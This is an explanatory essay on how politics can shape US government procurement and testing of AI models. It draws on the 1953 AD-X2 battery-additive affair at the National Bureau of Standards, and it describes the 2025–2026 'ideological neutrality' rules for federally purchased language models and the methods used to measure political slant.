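# Political influence on government partnerships with AI companies, and how testing can be kept technical

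## What makes a government decision about AI political or technical

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems from companies through procurement, which follows rules on competition and fair treatment of suppliers. They sign partnership agreements, usually voluntary, in which a company gives officials access to its models or staff outside an ordinary purchase. They test models before the public can use them, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. They also make binding rules about what companies may sell and to whom. In any of these dealings, officials can base their decision on a technical standard, which is a written criterion, fixed in advance, that a system can be repeatedly tested against. They can also base it on the company's politics, connections and quarrels with people in office. Many decisions mix the two, and outsiders often struggle to tell how much each mattered.

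### Customer, tester and regulator

A government can be a company's customer, the tester of its models and its regulator, all at the same time.

The US government has unusual power even as a customer. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that it can end a contract for its own convenience and order changes to the work, while a contractor who objects must usually keep performing and claim money afterwards. The Defense Department buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and its contract terms can become de facto rules for everyone, according to Axios' policy newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026). Its decisions also affect companies' private business. After the Pentagon excluded the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, a lawyer for the company told a court that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts.

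A tester sees a model before competitors and the public do, and an unfavourable finding can delay a launch or deter buyers. A regulator can refuse a licence, block an export or impose a fine. The US Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Carvão (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, supports such testing where it is narrow, expert and fast, but considers it risky without statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference.

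A government that holds all three roles can respond to what a company does in one role with a decision in another. A firm that turns down a contract term may worry about its export licence, and a firm that would rather not hand over an unreleased model may worry about contracts it hopes to win. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, described the Trump administration as using federal contracts as a mechanism of influence in the same week that it expanded its voluntary tests. This does not show that officials traded one for the other, but a company cannot rule that out and may give way before anyone threatens it. The government's leverage is limited because it also needs what these companies make, as Tillipman pointed out to Axios.

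### Where politics can enter

Politics can enter a decision at any stage. The people who write the criterion may already know how each company would score. Whoever appoints the people who apply it can replace them if they reach an unwelcome result. Officials who choose which companies to examine can use even a sound rule to punish a company that has annoyed them, by enforcing it against that company and ignoring four others that also broke it.

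Officials also choose what to publish. When OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, it did not identify the type of contract. Tillipman argues that without knowing the type, outsiders could not judge whether the limits on use were enforceable.

Finally, a company may offer something in return for a favourable decision, such as a donation, public praise or a concession in an unrelated dispute. The practice is much older than AI. A 1996 Supreme Court opinion quotes a party official who reportedly asked a businessman who was slow to support a mayor's campaign, "do you want a snow-removal contract or don't you?"

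### Four questions and an invented example

Suppose a benefits office wants software to summarise letters from claimants. It publishes a test of 1,000 letters. A model passes if it gets no more than 20 summaries wrong and never reveals one claimant's details to another. Two suppliers, Alder and Rowan, offer models at the same price. Both models pass, with 14 errors each and no leaks. The office gives the contract to Rowan.

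The test result cannot explain the choice, because both suppliers had the same one. Four questions help to find out what did:

- Did the government publish the criterion beforehand?
- Does the criterion measure a property of the system?
- Does the government apply it alike to similar companies?
- Can the company contest the result before someone independent?

If the call for bids had said that ties would go to the faster model, and Rowan's model took two seconds per letter while Alder's took five, Alder would have lost fairly. If Alder doubted the timings, it could ask a review body to have them run again.

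In a second version of the case, there is no tie-break rule, and Alder's chief executive criticised the minister on television a week before the award. The office explains that it chose Rowan as "the more dependable partner". Nobody had announced dependability as a criterion, and it describes the relationship with the firm rather than the software. Nobody examined how dependable Rowan is, and the office offers no way to challenge its view. All four answers are bad, but they do not prove that the minister took revenge, since the officials might have preferred Rowan's sales team. Proving motive would take further evidence, because the four questions show only how much room a decision left for politics.

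If Alder is also waiting for an export licence and has lent its next model to the government's testers, its directors may decide not to complain.

A government can have a good reason for a decision that looks political. For example, it may need to keep a security test secret so that attackers cannot prepare for it. It can still apply the test to every similar company and let a reviewer with security clearance check the result.

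### Choosing ends and applying criteria

Politics still has a place in buying and testing AI. Tests can't determine whether 20 errors in 1,000 letters is tolerable, whether a benefits office should use such software at all, or how much extra to pay for a domestic supplier. Elected governments exist partly to make these decisions, and voters can remove a government that makes them badly.

US procurement law contains many preferences that are political in origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) explains that agencies may reserve some competitions for small businesses, including those owned by women or disabled veterans, and may split orders to avoid depending on a single supplier. But Congress wrote these preferences into law, and any firm that qualifies can benefit.

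Political influence becomes a problem when it affects how a criterion is applied, not just which aim is chosen. If the minister thinks 14 errors is too many, she may lower the limit to 10 for the next competition, and both suppliers will have to improve. But she may not fail Alder for making 14 errors and pass Rowan with the same number.

Political and technical decisions are not always this easy to tell apart. A rule can use general words and still fit only one company. A ban on suppliers whose founders have criticised the government would be public and would apply to everyone, which is why it matters that a criterion measures the system. It is harder to judge a sensible technical requirement that officials adopt because they know a particular firm cannot meet it. The four questions may not reveal a problem in that case, so an observer has to look at the timing, what officials said, and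 whether they had cared about the requirement before.

### The objection that metrics are political too

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that a measurement isn't neutral just because it produces a number. Whoever designs an evaluation decides whose harms count, which abilities matter, and which languages and social groups a model has to serve. The benefits office's test has this problem because it counts errors across all letters together. If nearly all the mistakes fall on the few letters in Spanish, a model can pass while serving Spanish speakers badly, even though nobody openly decided that this was acceptable.

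Abdu and Jacobs base their argument on the difference between an evaluation and a standard. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization develop standards slowly, by getting experts and affected groups to agree. In other industries, engineers then evaluate products against the agreed standard. In AI, they argue, evaluations have come first and taken the place of agreed standards. New benchmarks, the shared tests that researchers use to compare models, appear constantly, and the companies that sell the models design many of them. People who want a certain result can choose a test that gives it. Scores may also be only weakly linked to the quality people care about. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a bar exam, for example, but practising law differs from passing the exam.

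The essay relies on examples and the wording of company and government documents, so it does not establish how often hidden choices distort real decisions. But it is hard to deny its central point that a technical criterion always contains somebody's view of what matters.

A narrower distinction between political and technical questions still holds. Once a government has fixed a test, whether it treated Alder's 14 errors like Rowan's is a question of fact, regardless of who designed the test or why. Abdu and Jacobs write that governance by evaluation "is not the problem", and they ask policymakers to ensure that standards come before evaluations and that the public has a voice in both. They doubt that this would remove the politics, because industry has often dominated standards bodies too. But it would let people have the political argument earlier and openly, before anyone knows which company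 stands to lose.

The objection also makes one of the four questions more demanding. For a criterion to measure a property of the system, the score has to track the quality officials say they are testing. It isn't enough that the system produces the score.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the opposite of political pressure on companies, because the industry influences the decisions of the body that oversees it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, cite a definition under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation that an industry has more resources than the scattered public and more to gain from shaping any given law, so regulation shifts in its favour. This effect is stronger when technology changes quickly and officials know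 less about it than the companies do. Capture does not require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes. However, that paper questions whether industry is the main worry, since technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors and many other interest groups would try to influence a central AI regulator.

Nobody has good figures on how far capture of AI policy extends. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but they say they did not try to measure its extent. The list is broad and includes overselling a product and complaining about unfair rules. Two people who labeled the articles separately chose identical labels for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. Some narrower findings are easier to interpret.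 The articles contained ten cases of people moving between public office and industry, and in four of these an official held a stake in a company while in office.

A captured criterion can get good answers to all four questions. Suppose that Rowan's engineers had helped to draft the benefits office's test, and had made it so elaborate that only a large firm could afford to prepare for it. The test would be public, measure the software, apply to everyone and let losers appeal, but it would still favour Rowan. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful companies have pushed for complex standards in other fields for this reason. Keeping companies out of the drafting also has a drawback, because they have much of the expertise needed to write a good test.

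### Three ideas from US law

American law offers a company like Alder three main ways to attack a decision, and each has large gaps.

A 1984 statute makes full and open competition the default for federal purchases. An agency must let every responsible supplier bid, meaning every supplier with the money, skills, record and integrity to do the job. The statute has seven exceptions, including urgency, national security and cases where only one source is suitable. An agency that uses an exception must usually publish a written justification. The Congressional Research Service calculates that in fiscal year 2025 agencies committed almost $278 billion, 35% of all contract money, without full and open competition.

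A supplier who has lost out can file a bid protest with the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, Congress's audit body) or a specialised court. The GAO is quicker, and a protest there generally freezes the contract. Its decisions are only recommendations, but agencies usually follow them. In one case, the Labor Department gave rival firms eight days to show that they could run a training centre, then awarded the contract to the existing operator before that deadline. The GAO upheld a rival's protest. These competition rules do not cover "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of deal that the Pentagon appears to use for much of its AI, according to Tillipman's reading of press reports. Under such a deal, a company has only the dispute procedure it negotiated.

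"Arbitrary and capricious" review applies to federal agencies more widely. A court can cancel an agency's decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The court does not judge whether the decision was the best one, but it considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, so lawyers cannot defend the decision with new reasons later. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) lists the limits of this review. Courts review only final actions with legal consequences, which can exclude press releases and negotiating positions. The President does not count as an agency. Judges sometimes defer heavily to an agency's scientific predictions,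 which may make a decision harder to overturn if officials present it as technical.

Government retaliation for protected speech can violate the First Amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment* (2025), the person suing must show that the Constitution protected their speech, that an official took a serious step against them, and that the speech was a motivating factor in that step. The official can then avoid liability by proving that they would have taken the same step without the speech.

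The Supreme Court extended this protection to government contractors in 1996, in the case of Umbehr, a Kansas rubbish haulier who had lost a county contract after publicly criticising the county's commissioners. In a companion case, *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the Court sided with a towing company that had refused to contribute to a mayor's campaign, according to FIRE's summary. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that detailed procurement laws handle favouritism better than a blunt constitutional ban. The majority in Umbehr's case took the same laws as a sign that governments can keep political bias out of contracting without great difficulty.

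The protection is limited in three ways. Courts give weight to the government's reasonable view of its own interests as a buyer. Since a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, victims of retaliation by federal officials generally cannot win damages and have to seek a court order to stop the conduct. The opinion on FindLaw covered only contractors who already had a business relationship with the government, and left open whether a new bidder such as Alder could sue.

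## The 1953 battery additive affair at the US standards bureau

In 1953 the US Commerce Secretary forced out the head of the National Bureau of Standards, whose scientists had found a product called AD-X2 worthless. AD-X2 was a powder that its seller said would revive dying car batteries. The bureau later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A director of the centre lost the job in 2026.

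### The bureau as a tester

Product testing took about 1% of the bureau's budget in 1952, and tests for regulators cost only $25,000, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history. More than half of the testing was to check that cement bought by the government met contract specifications. The bureau tested brand-name products only when another agency asked, gave that agency the results, and avoided naming brands in public. It could not punish anyone, but its findings were relied on by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, and the Post Office, which could cut off a fraudulent seller's mail.

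As a lead-acid battery discharges, lead sulfate forms on its plates. If the battery then stands unused, the sulfate hardens into larger crystals and the battery becomes hard to recharge. Since about 1915, sellers had offered battery additives, in powder and liquid form, to counter this. The bureau examined more than 100 of them over 30 years and found none that helped. From 1931 it sent out a leaflet that condemned additives in general without naming any brand.

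Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, began selling the battery additive AD-X2 in the late 1940s. The bureau's chemists found that it was almost entirely magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt), a mixture they already knew. Ritchie's consultant Merle Randall, a respected retired chemistry professor, insisted that AD-X2 behaved differently. Ritchie complained that the bureau was condemning his product without a trial.

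Ritchie had some reason to complain. In 1948 the bureau declined to test AD-X2. The bureau's battery chief then tested it on his own initiative in January 1949, but his letters as late as June implied that he had not. In 1950 the bureau broke its own policy by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against false advertising, publish its negative verdict on AD-X2 by name. The group distributed 50,000 copies. In January 1951 the bureau published Circular 504, a fuller report on additives, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 by the end of that year. He asked his distributors to write to Congress, and 28 senators and one congressman took up the matter with the bureau.

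### The blind test of June 1952

Allen Astin, a physicist who had become director in late 1951, hoped to end the dispute with a test that Ritchie had proposed. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) describes the procedure. The Navy supplied 25 heavy-duty batteries that had stood for about four years. Ritchie helped to inspect them and approved 16, which a battery shop rewired as 32 smaller ones. Astin and one helper from outside the battery laboratory used a table of random numbers to pick half of these for treatment, and only Astin knew which ones were treated.

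The staff charged all 32 batteries for about four days, on a schedule Ritchie had set. They discharged 22 and measured the energy delivered. They took the other ten apart, and nine judges, including Ritchie, compared the plates without knowing which batteries had been treated with the powder.

The bureau needed the untreated half because slow charging alone often revives a run-down battery, and AD-X2's instructions called for slow charging. Astin later told the Senate that if the bureau had treated every battery, it would have had the same experience as Ritchie's satisfied customers.

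The judges could not tell the treated plates from the untreated ones. In one part of the test, the treated batteries delivered about 5 watt-hours more than the untreated ones, but the standard error was 12, so the difference could easily be chance. In the other part, they delivered slightly less. At 300 amperes, roughly the current needed to start an engine, the untreated batteries delivered 6 to 7 watt-hours more each, a statistically significant difference suggesting that the powder, if it had any effect, did slight harm.

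Ritchie rejected the result because of a dispute over diluting the acid. He had wanted staff to replace some acid with water in any cell where the acid became too concentrated. The bureau objected that the powder raised the reading, so treated cells would get water and untreated ones would not, which would spoil the comparison. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher threshold, at which staff would dilute every cell on the same charging line. No line reached it. Nobody had put this change in writing, and Ritchie denied agreeing to it. He called it "ruinous" and listed nine other departures from his procedure. The bureau replied that he had never asked to stop the test. The bureau's scientific reason for the change was sound, but the lack of a signed agreement gave Ritchie an argument that he used for years.

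### The rival tests

Ritchie's supporters cited other tests. The best known came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the chemical engineer Harold Weber ran experiments for the Senate Select Committee on Small Business. In December 1952 Weber reported eight differences between treated and untreated cells. The committee's staff issued a press release in which Keith Laidler, a chemist Ritchie had earlier hired as a consultant, said the work fully supported Ritchie's claims.

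MIT had not concluded that. A member of its team had written that he could not link the effects to any benefit in normal use, but the press release left his comment out. Weber had used very dilute acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. According to Physics Today's *The Astin Case*, most of his tests also drew only 5 to 10 amperes, while starting a car took 200 to 300. When the bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of the eight differences: treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. An ordinary mixture of the two salts had the same effect. Weber told the Senate in June 1953 that his experiments supported no conclusion about the product's commercial value.

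Tests in working vehicles gave mixed results. A private firm, the U.S. Testing Company, ran a 362-day field trial for Ritchie, and the Commerce Secretary thought it made the customers' reports credible. NIST says the tests done for the seller have little validity, though it does not analyse this one. Two of the six main military test sites also reported good results. But an Army trial on 200 batteries, with untreated cells for comparison, found no benefit.

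### The Secretary's case

Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, became Commerce Secretary in January 1953 under the new president, Dwight Eisenhower. He had been a director of a company that believed AD-X2 had revived one of its batteries. In February the Post Office barred Ritchie from receiving mail, citing fraud. Weeks asked the Post Office to suspend the order, and it lapsed after three days. On 24 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, told Astin to resign.

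Weeks explained himself to the Senate committee a week later. People remember his statement for the remark that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place", but he also pointed out that the bureau, which was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products, could in practice destroy one, because the Post Office treated it as a "Supreme Court" on questions of fraud. He said small companies, unlike large ones, could not hire experts to fight back. The bureau, he added, had condemned AD-X2 as one of a class, resisted testing it, and discussed its planned publications with people who might want it off the market.

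Weeks had found no complaint from a single user. Truck and bus fleet operators kept buying the powder, and Senator Edward Thye, the committee's chairman, told Astin that people who bought the product again and again "can't be all fools". Nobody thought the powder dangerous, and Weeks argued that the government should have to show substantial harm to the public before it used such powers.

Much of this was fair, and NIST accepts that Weeks described the bureau's power largely accurately. The satisfied customers were weaker evidence, because almost none of them had left half their batteries untreated for comparison. The powder came with instructions to clean the terminals and charge slowly, and following those instructions could alone explain their success. Astin told Thye that a fleet owner who treated half the fleet and checked both halves monthly would have real evidence. But Astin could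 not prove why so many experienced mechanics were mistaken. The historian Martin (2025) considers the senators' question reasonable and thinks the bureau's statistical reasoning was too new and obscure to persuade them.

Weeks was entitled to decide whether the state should stop people from buying a harmless, useless powder, because that is a political question. He could have asked the Post Office and the FTC to leave such products alone. Instead, he removed Astin as director and ordered the withdrawal of Circular 504 until someone had run new tests. Astin had written to him on 4 March, urging him to have the work examined first by the National Academy of Sciences or the bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of five scientists set up by law, but received no reply.

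### How the dismissal came undone

The news broke on 31 March, when a column by Drew Pearson ran in the *Washington Post* and some 300 other newspapers. Weeks testified that afternoon. Newspapers across the country ran hostile editorials, and scientific societies protested. On 8 April the American Institute of Physics asked Weeks to clarify the matter publicly, but two days later he declined to say more.

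As many as 400 bureau employees threatened to leave, by NIST's count, though Martin writes only of "scores" of technical staff. The threat was credible because industry was offering them high salaries, and serious because the bureau also developed weapons. On 13 April the head of its ordnance work warned in a memorandum that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile programme. He expected his divisions to become useless within a year unless someone resolved the matter fairly.

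Weeks had also promised the Senate an expert study of the bureau, and he needed eminent scientists for it. On 14 April Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to organise a review of the battery work unless Astin stayed on for the time being. On 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin would remain until the studies were complete. He now said their differences had nothing to do with scientific findings, although his Senate statement had dealt almost entirely with AD-X2. The timing suggests that the press and the societies alone could not have moved him. Time magazine credited "scientific outrage and threatened resignations" for the reversal.

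The Senate hearings in June did little to help Astin's scientific case. Eleven of the twelve minor witnesses supported the additive. But Astin impressed the senators as an honest official, and when Weeks asked the Visiting Committee for a list of possible successors, its members unanimously told him to keep Astin. Weeks reinstated Astin on 21 August.

The Academy's verdict on the batteries came more than two months later, so it cannot have caused the reinstatement, though the promise of a review had kept Astin in his post. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the committee called the bureau's battery testing "excellent". The committee found the available data sufficient to support the bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit", and recommended that the bureau stop testing it.

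### What happened to the bureau and the powder

Sheaffer lost his authority over the bureau in August and resigned in September. Weeks became one of the bureau's strongest supporters. A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended more basic research, yearly reviews by panels from scientific and engineering societies, and a transfer of weapons work to the military. About 2,000 employees moved to Army and Navy laboratories that autumn. The committee also wanted the Secretary to share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, so that the bureau could keep to the science. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. As far as NIST can determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on distributing Circular 504.

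The government's first actions against Ritchie failed. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order the day before Astin's reinstatement, saying it could not prove an intent to deceive. The FTC charged Ritchie with false advertising in 1954 and held 103 hearing sessions, after which an examiner decided that the users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. The full commission dismissed the case in 1956. Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government, and in 1960 the FTC ordered him to stop making false claims. He also sued the government for $2.4 million, but asked for a dismissal after seeing its defence.

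The bureau had meanwhile put the powder into three of six cells in its own power supply and left them in service. After ten and a half years the treated cells had 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells are too few to prove that AD-X2 ruins batteries, but the result does not support the claim that it helps them.

### The four questions, and who enforced the answers

The bureau's tests do fairly well on the four questions. They measured the product directly, and the bureau reached the same conclusion about every similar mixture. Before the 1952 test, it agreed with the seller on nearly all of the procedure. It treated sellers less evenly, since it let the Better Business Bureau single out AD-X2 by name. Ritchie could contest the findings before a Post Office examiner and before the FTC. He chose not to appear before the examiner, and he won at the FTC. Neither body was equipped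 to judge the science, and the scientific review that Ritchie and Astin both needed came only after the crisis.

The dismissal fails all four criteria. No published rule made customer satisfaction a test of the bureau's work, and satisfaction did not measure how the powder affected a battery. No earlier director had faced a demand to resign. Astin had nowhere to appeal, because his post was professional only by custom. Civil service rules did not cover it, and he served at the president's pleasure.

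The bureau had formal protections, but they did not take effect automatically. The law required the Visiting Committee to report to the Secretary every year, but he did not have to consult it before removing the director, and all but one of its members learned of the dismissal from newspapers. The Academy could review the battery work only if he asked. These bodies gained influence when their members withheld the cooperation he wanted, while hundreds of employees prepared to walk out.

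That kind of protection depends on circumstances. The staff could get jobs elsewhere, and some of them built missiles. Astin was also mild and politically unthreatening. Martin suggests that the outcome might have been different under his predecessor, Edward Condon, an outspoken liberal whom anti-communist politicians had hounded from the post in 1951. Congress passed no law after the affair, so later directors had no protected appointment either. The transfer of the weapons divisions also removed the employees the government most needed to keep.

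## The US rule that federal AI must be ideologically neutral

The US government requires the large language models (LLMs) it buys to be politically neutral, although neutrality, unlike a battery's output, has no agreed unit of measurement. LLMs are AI models that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. President Trump set the requirement in July 2025, and the White House budget office turned it into instructions for agencies that December. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts agencies across the government use, wrote the requirement into a contract clause and then removed most of the political wording.

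### The order of July 2025

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) opens with Trump's reasons for the order, including three examples of AI output. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order does not name the models. It blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), a label for efforts to widen opportunity for disadvantaged groups, and describes DEI as an ideology that distorts facts about race and sex.

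Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

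The neutrality principle covers both how a model behaves and what its developer intended, which do not always match. A model can acquire a slant from its training text, and it would then not be a neutral tool even though its developer had encoded nothing on purpose. The exception for visible judgments makes the principle even harder to apply. Trump told the budget office to let vendors be transparent by disclosing a model's evaluations or its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A company that openly instructed its model to favour one party might therefore satisfy the rule for developers, though few people would call the model neutral.

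Trump also told the budget office to allow for technical limitations, give vendors latitude in how they comply, and make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. If a vendor breaks the neutrality terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for taking the model out of service.

### What vendors must disclose

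The budget office's director, Vought (2025), issued the instructions on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. His memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

From that day, agencies had to put neutrality terms into every new LLM order or request for bids. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Where practicable, they should add the terms to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The memorandum expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

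An agency must ask every vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a channel through which users can complain about biased answers

None of these has to include a test of political slant, although a model card may contain one. If an agency wants more information, for example because the public will use the model, it can ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy any government other than the federal one, which would include US states. Vought put bias tests in this optional group, so an agency may also ask for the vendor's test results and method, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".

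An agency can therefore follow the memorandum and buy a model without seeing any measurement of its slant. Any measurement it does see will probably come from the vendor. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vought had a practical reason to keep the demands modest, because agencies often buy LLMs through resellers who know little about how developers trained the models.

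The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where they can. Agencies need not apply the terms to models they get under a free, open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Vought also recognised that neutrality matters more in some uses than in others. He expected truth-seeking to be the more relevant principle for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

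To make the terms enforceable, agencies should declare the relevant disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment". This supports ending a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The sanction therefore depends heavily on documents, which officials can check more easily than whether a model is politically neutral.

### The contract clause, from draft to policy

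GSA first circulated a clause in January 2026, according to the law firm alert *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The version released in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), again named DEI as a dogma and went well beyond disclosure. GSA could run its own automated tests on a model at any time, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The contractor had to supply the tools for these tests, but GSA did not have to reveal the questions or the method. The draft also barred a model from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies, a demand similar to the "all lawful uses" term that the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over.

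After industry objected, GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August.

The June draft was more precise about how a contractor might break the neutrality rule. According to Letson and colleagues, it covered the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), system prompts and the documents a model looks up while answering. This put more responsibility on integrators, the firms that build other companies' models into products for the government, because they often write the system prompts.

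Vendors also gained some protection. GSA would have to explain why it was ending a contract, and the vendor would owe decommissioning costs only if it had received a specific written notice and failed to fix the problem. GSA could still generally keep its tests secret. But *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the agency would have to reveal them if it acted against a vendor because of bias.

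GSA received more than 75 comments, and Will (2026) described the main objections in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control. The chipmaker Nvidia warned that publishers of open models, who may have no dealings with the government, could not meet the obligations and would drop out of federal contracting. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that firms supplying someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality.

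GSA released the final text at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, as had the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The neutrality terms changed as follows:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort the contractor owes | "Commercial efforts" | No such qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
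| Ban on partisan judgments | Yes, with DEI as the example | Yes, extended to system prompts and training data | Removed |
| Government may suspend the model | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

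For a $2 million order, the cap limits the vendor's decommissioning bill to $500,000. It does not limit the vendor's lost income. Under the wider power to suspend a model, a vendor can also lose work without being found to have broken the contract.

The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. GSA planned to add the clause to its main set of standing contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, published on 27 November by the technology blogger Zava (2026), still described the formal rulemaking as a future step.

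The requirement still applies without the phrase, because Trump's order and Vought's memorandum still bind agencies. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, welcomed the change in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) but said GSA could do only so much while the order stood. She thought the revisions showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods connected with the principles if the government asks. They must also report within seven days any change that materially increases the bias of a model's answers, which requires some way to measure bias.

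### How testers measure political slant

Testers have four main methods, and each measures something different.

With paired prompts, a tester sends a model two requests that differ only in which political side they take, then compares the answers. Suppose the first request is for a 300-word essay arguing that Congress should raise the minimum wage, and the second is for one arguing that it should not. The model answers the first with 310 words and four pieces of evidence. It answers the second with 180 words, one piece of evidence and a closing paragraph on why many economists disagree. A grader, either a person or another AI model, scores each essay from 0 to 10 for how well it does what the user asked. The first essay gets 9 and the second gets 5, a gap of 4 points in favour of a higher minimum wage.

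One pair is weak evidence because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The tester therefore repeats each request, covers many topics and decides how to combine the gaps. A model might favour the left by 4 points on 50 topics and the right by 4 points on another 50. If the tester counts gaps to the left as positive and gaps to the right as negative, the average is zero and the model looks neutral, even though it treated one side worse on every topic. The average is 4 points if the tester ignores direction. The order and the memorandum don't specify which calculation to use.

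Paired prompts also expose a conflict between the two principles. A model that argues equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they do not would be even-handed, but would mislead people about a question scientists have answered. Someone has to decide which disputes are about values, where both sides deserve equal treatment, and which are about facts, where they may not. The minimum wage debate involves both, since people disagree about how it affects jobs and about how much those effects should count.

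Human ratings measure how slanted an answer seems to readers. A tester shows people a model's answers and asks whether they lean left or right, ideally without revealing which company made the model. The result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose Republicans rate an answer 1.2 points left of neutral and Democrats rate it 0.2 points left. A panel with equal numbers of each gives an average of 0.7, while a panel that is two thirds Democrats gives about 0.53 for the same answer. Readers may also see slant in an accurate answer that contradicts their beliefs.

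Refusal rates are the easiest measure to calculate. If a model declines 12 of 200 requests from a left-wing viewpoint and 30 of 200 matching requests from a right-wing one, the rates are 6% and 15%. Comparing them can reveal a serious difference in service, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers the model gives. A model that refused every political request would have equal rates but be useless to an office that handles political subjects.

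In a forced-choice questionnaire, the model has to agree or disagree with statements such as "The government should reduce income inequality", and the tester uses its answers to place it on a scale from left to right. The method is cheap and easy to repeat. However, few civil servants ask a model for its opinions, and the test may force a model to pick a side when it would normally set out both. Rewording a statement or changing the order of the options can also change the answer.

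These methods can produce opposite results for the same model. For example, a hypothetical model called Elm might pick the left-leaning option on 42 of 60 questionnaire items, but write equally good essays for both sides and refuse 3% of requests from each. A balanced panel might find that its answers to open questions lean slightly left. The vendor could truthfully cite the essays and a critic the questionnaire, and an official could use either one to justify a decision already made about whether to keep Elm. Abdu and Jacobs warned about this kind of choice between tests.

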